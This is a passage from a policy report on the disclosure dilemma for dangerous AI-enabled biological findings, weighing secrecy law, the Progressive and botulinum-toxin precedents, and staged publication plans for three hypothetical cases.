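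Conditions on federal funding also have limited reach. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) notes that President Trump revoked an earlier policy on dangerous pathogen research in May 2025. The July 2026 policy on high-risk research leaves out most purely computational work.

Under a 2009 executive order, officials can classify a dangerous finding only if the government owns or controls the information, or if someone produced it for the government. The results of the government's own tests could qualify, but a finding that a university made with private money normally would not. The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. Outsiders can rarely check whether officials obey this rule, because they can't see the documents.

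Patent law gives the government more power over private work. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must keep an application secret if a government agency decides that publishing it would harm national security. The inventor must also keep the invention secret or risk a fine or prison. The Federation of American Scientists points out that this power covers private inventions that the government neither owns nor controls. A secrecy order lasts up to a year, but officials can keep renewing it.

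The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. Officials imposed 356 new orders that year, none of them on private inventors. Over five years, they imposed 76 on private inventors. The Patent Office estimates in a Federal Register notice (2025) that it will receive only about five petitions a year to lift an order.

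*Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) explains why private inventors have trouble challenging an order. The list of topics that can trigger a review is classified, so an inventor may not learn what the problem is. The latest public list, from 1971, includes both chemical warfare agents and inflatable boats. A 1980 congressional report called inventors' right to claim compensation "more illusory than real".

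For AI findings, the larger limitation is that this power depends on a patent application. A firm might try to patent a design tool, but a scientist who discovers that an existing tool is dangerous usually has nothing to patent. Even an inventor who applies may already have published the work, because US law generally allows an application up to a year after the inventor discloses it.

Courts are very reluctant to ban publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, because officials had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Nestor argues that secrecy orders on private inventors may fail the same test, but few inventors have asked a court to decide.

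The government came closer to winning in 1979, when it sued *The Progressive*, a political magazine, over an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. But the Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article in March. He recognised that wrongly blocking it would seriously damage free speech, but feared that wrongly allowing it could open the way to nuclear annihilation.

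The ban lasted about six months. During the case, similar information turned out to have been on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. In September a newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher that described much of the same design. The government dropped its lawsuit, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No appeals court ruled on the ban. By suing, the government had also publicly confirmed that Morland's account was worth suppressing.

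A biological case would be harder for the government because no equivalent law makes information about biological weapons secret from the start. Officials might still persuade a judge to block publication of complete instructions for making a contagious pathogen, since that could cause the kind of irreparable damage Justice Stewart had in mind. They would be much less likely to stop a scientist from saying that a named tool is dangerous. In practice, if the US government wants to keep a finding quiet, it usually has to persuade whoever made the finding not to publish it.

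### The case for withholding

If officials don't yet know how dangerous a piece of information is, withholding it is the safer mistake, because they can still publish it later but can't withdraw it once it's out. The judge in the *Progressive* case reasoned this way about the hydrogen bomb. The argument is arguably stronger in biology, where an attacker needs much less equipment and a contagious pathogen spreads by itself. Published details may also become more dangerous with time, because an attacker who can't use them now can keep them until a better AI model can explain them.

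One careless group can also undo the caution of all the others. Suppose that ten groups have independently discovered the same dangerous capability, and that each is only 5% likely to publish the details. The chance that none of them publishes is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that the details come out. With 20 groups, that chance rises to 64%. Bostrom and two colleagues called this problem the unilateralist's curse. The group that publishes is likely to be one that has underestimated the danger.

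The groups can reduce this risk by consulting each other before publishing, but giving every group a veto creates the opposite problem. If each of the ten groups is 5% likely to mistake a harmless finding for a dangerous one, there is also a 40% chance that at least one of them blocks it. A majority vote makes both errors less likely, because six of the ten groups would have to be wrong. This protection is much weaker if all ten rely on the same misleading test, so it helps to include someone who has examined the evidence separately.

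Such a vote is difficult to organise among groups that don't know about one another. A national coordinator or a body like IBBIS may receive several reports of the same danger, so it could connect the groups. It could then tell each group that others have chosen to wait, without revealing who they are.

### The case for openness

Defenders often need the same details as attackers. A DNA supplier can't update its screening if a warning describes the danger too vaguely, and a vaccine researcher can't test a treatment against a threat nobody will describe. Sharing the details with a selected group helps only the people the organisers thought to include.

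The clearest example is a dispute over a toxin. In 2013, researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported finding, in a sick baby, what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not block. They withheld its genetic sequence, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed to publish without it. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, several of whom had served on NSABB, praised this as responsible publishing.

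Other scientists then had great difficulty checking the claim. KNKX (2014), a public radio station, reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had asked for the bacterial strain in 2011 but did not receive it until January 2014. An Army researcher told the station that with earlier information "we could have had a jump on things". CIDRAP reported in 2015 that when CDC scientists and colleagues tested the toxin, an existing antitoxin blocked it completely. The original team may have used a weaker antitoxin.

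The most alarming part of the finding was therefore wrong, and secrecy had helped the mistake go unnoticed. The same could happen with an AI tool that looks dangerous. In the worked example for Case B, most positive results from a first test were false alarms. If officials withhold the tests as well as the designs, outsiders can't notice the flaw.

Secrecy can also protect people who have behaved badly. A company could cite biosecurity to hide that it released a chatbot too early, and officials could cite it to hide weak evidence for a restriction. The Commerce Department never published its evidence for the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

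Defenders of openness also argue that withholding often achieves little because somebody else will soon discover the same thing. Two laboratories made transmissible bird flu at about the same time, so redacting one paper would have done little if the other had appeared in full. In the *Progressive* case, an amateur worked out much of the bomb's design while the government was still in court. AI tools may make such independent discoveries more common, since anyone with a copy of an open-weight tool can run the same tests as the person who first discovered the danger.

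There may also be few attackers waiting for the details. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA supplier, told Michigan Public that the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. That number is reassuring but incomplete, because it can't include attackers who used a supplier that doesn't screen orders or who haven't yet found a design worth ordering.

### Where the two sides part

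Nearly everyone in these disputes accepts that some defenders should get the details and that the existence of a danger should eventually be disclosed. Both the majority and the minority on NSABB saw a critical need for a secure way to share sensitive research. The disputes are mainly about whether such sharing works, how long a secret will last, and how much the withheld details would help an attacker.

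The precedents differ on whether sharing works, for a fairly clear reason. In the Microsoft case, defenders got what they needed because the team brought them in early, and an independent organisation now handles requests. In the bird flu case, governments tried to create an access scheme after the papers were written, and failed. In the botulinum case, much of the delay came from the researchers' control of the strain, so it is better evidence against leaving the discoverers in charge than against withholding details from the public. Paul Keim, a former NSABB chair, still approved of the redaction, but thought the sequence should have gone confidentially to other researchers, either through someone without a conflict of interest or with a date for its eventual release.

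How long a secret will last depends on how many others could discover it. If each of the ten groups in the earlier example had a 5% chance of publishing in any given year, the details would have about a 65% chance of staying secret for the ten months that Microsoft's repair took, but only about a 21% chance of staying secret for three years. Withholding is therefore much easier to justify to gain time for a particular repair than as a permanent policy.

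For some AI tools, testers can measure how hard it is to reproduce a finding from a redacted paper. AISI's study of coding agents that try to rebuild biological tools is a good model. The redaction is nearly worthless if an agent can reproduce the finding in a weekend, but the missing details are probably worth protecting if several skilled teams fail after months of work.

A similar trial could show how much the details help attackers and defenders. Researchers could give one group a full report about a harmless stand-in and another group a redacted version, then compare their progress. They could also ask DNA suppliers to update their screening using only the redacted version. If the suppliers did as well without the details, there would be little defensive reason to publish them. Such trials would not settle every case, but even a few would give officials better evidence than intuition.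 After its divided vote, NSABB admitted that its members had relied on "informed but subjective judgments".

A government that restricts a tool should almost always publish its legal power to do so, the general kind of danger, and the date when it will review the restriction, since these details wouldn't help an attacker much. The public also has a reasonable claim to know that somebody is checking AI tools for such dangers. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that people need to know the most powerful models "are being reviewed for high-end national security risks".

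### Publishing in the three cases

In Case A, the company should say nothing publicly until it has blocked the dangerous task, which may take only days. It should also warn rival developers privately. Once the block is in place, it can publish the general type of task, how much the chatbot helped novices and when the new filter took effect. It should withhold the test questions and answers, since they might work on another company's model. The evaluator should be free to publish its own summary, so that readers don't have to rely on the company's account.

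The firm in Case B has to tell its few hundred customers that it has suspended a function, so the news will spread anyway. Naming the firm does little harm once the firm checks every customer's identity. The scientist can publish the general finding after the government laboratory has confirmed it, and leave the designs with an independent access board. If the board wants to admit researchers outside the European Union, it should first ask whether it needs an export licence, to avoid repeating Fouchier's experience.

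Case C is the hardest because revealing the tool's name is itself dangerous. Japan and Canada should prepare two statements. If a journalist learns the name before the main DNA suppliers have updated their screening, the governments should say only that they are investigating a biological design tool and have alerted those who can defend against it. They should not confirm the name or describe the test. Once the suppliers are ready, the governments can issue a fuller statement that names the tool and explains the danger in general terms, so that laboratories can secure or delete their copies.

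The researcher who discovered the danger will probably want to publish the test method. An access board could instead hold the method and give it to approved scientists, with a review after a year. At that review, anyone who wants to keep the method secret should have to justify doing so. If the British test finds no danger, the governments should tell the university and the researcher at once, and correct any public report that named the tool, because laboratories may otherwise avoid it for years.
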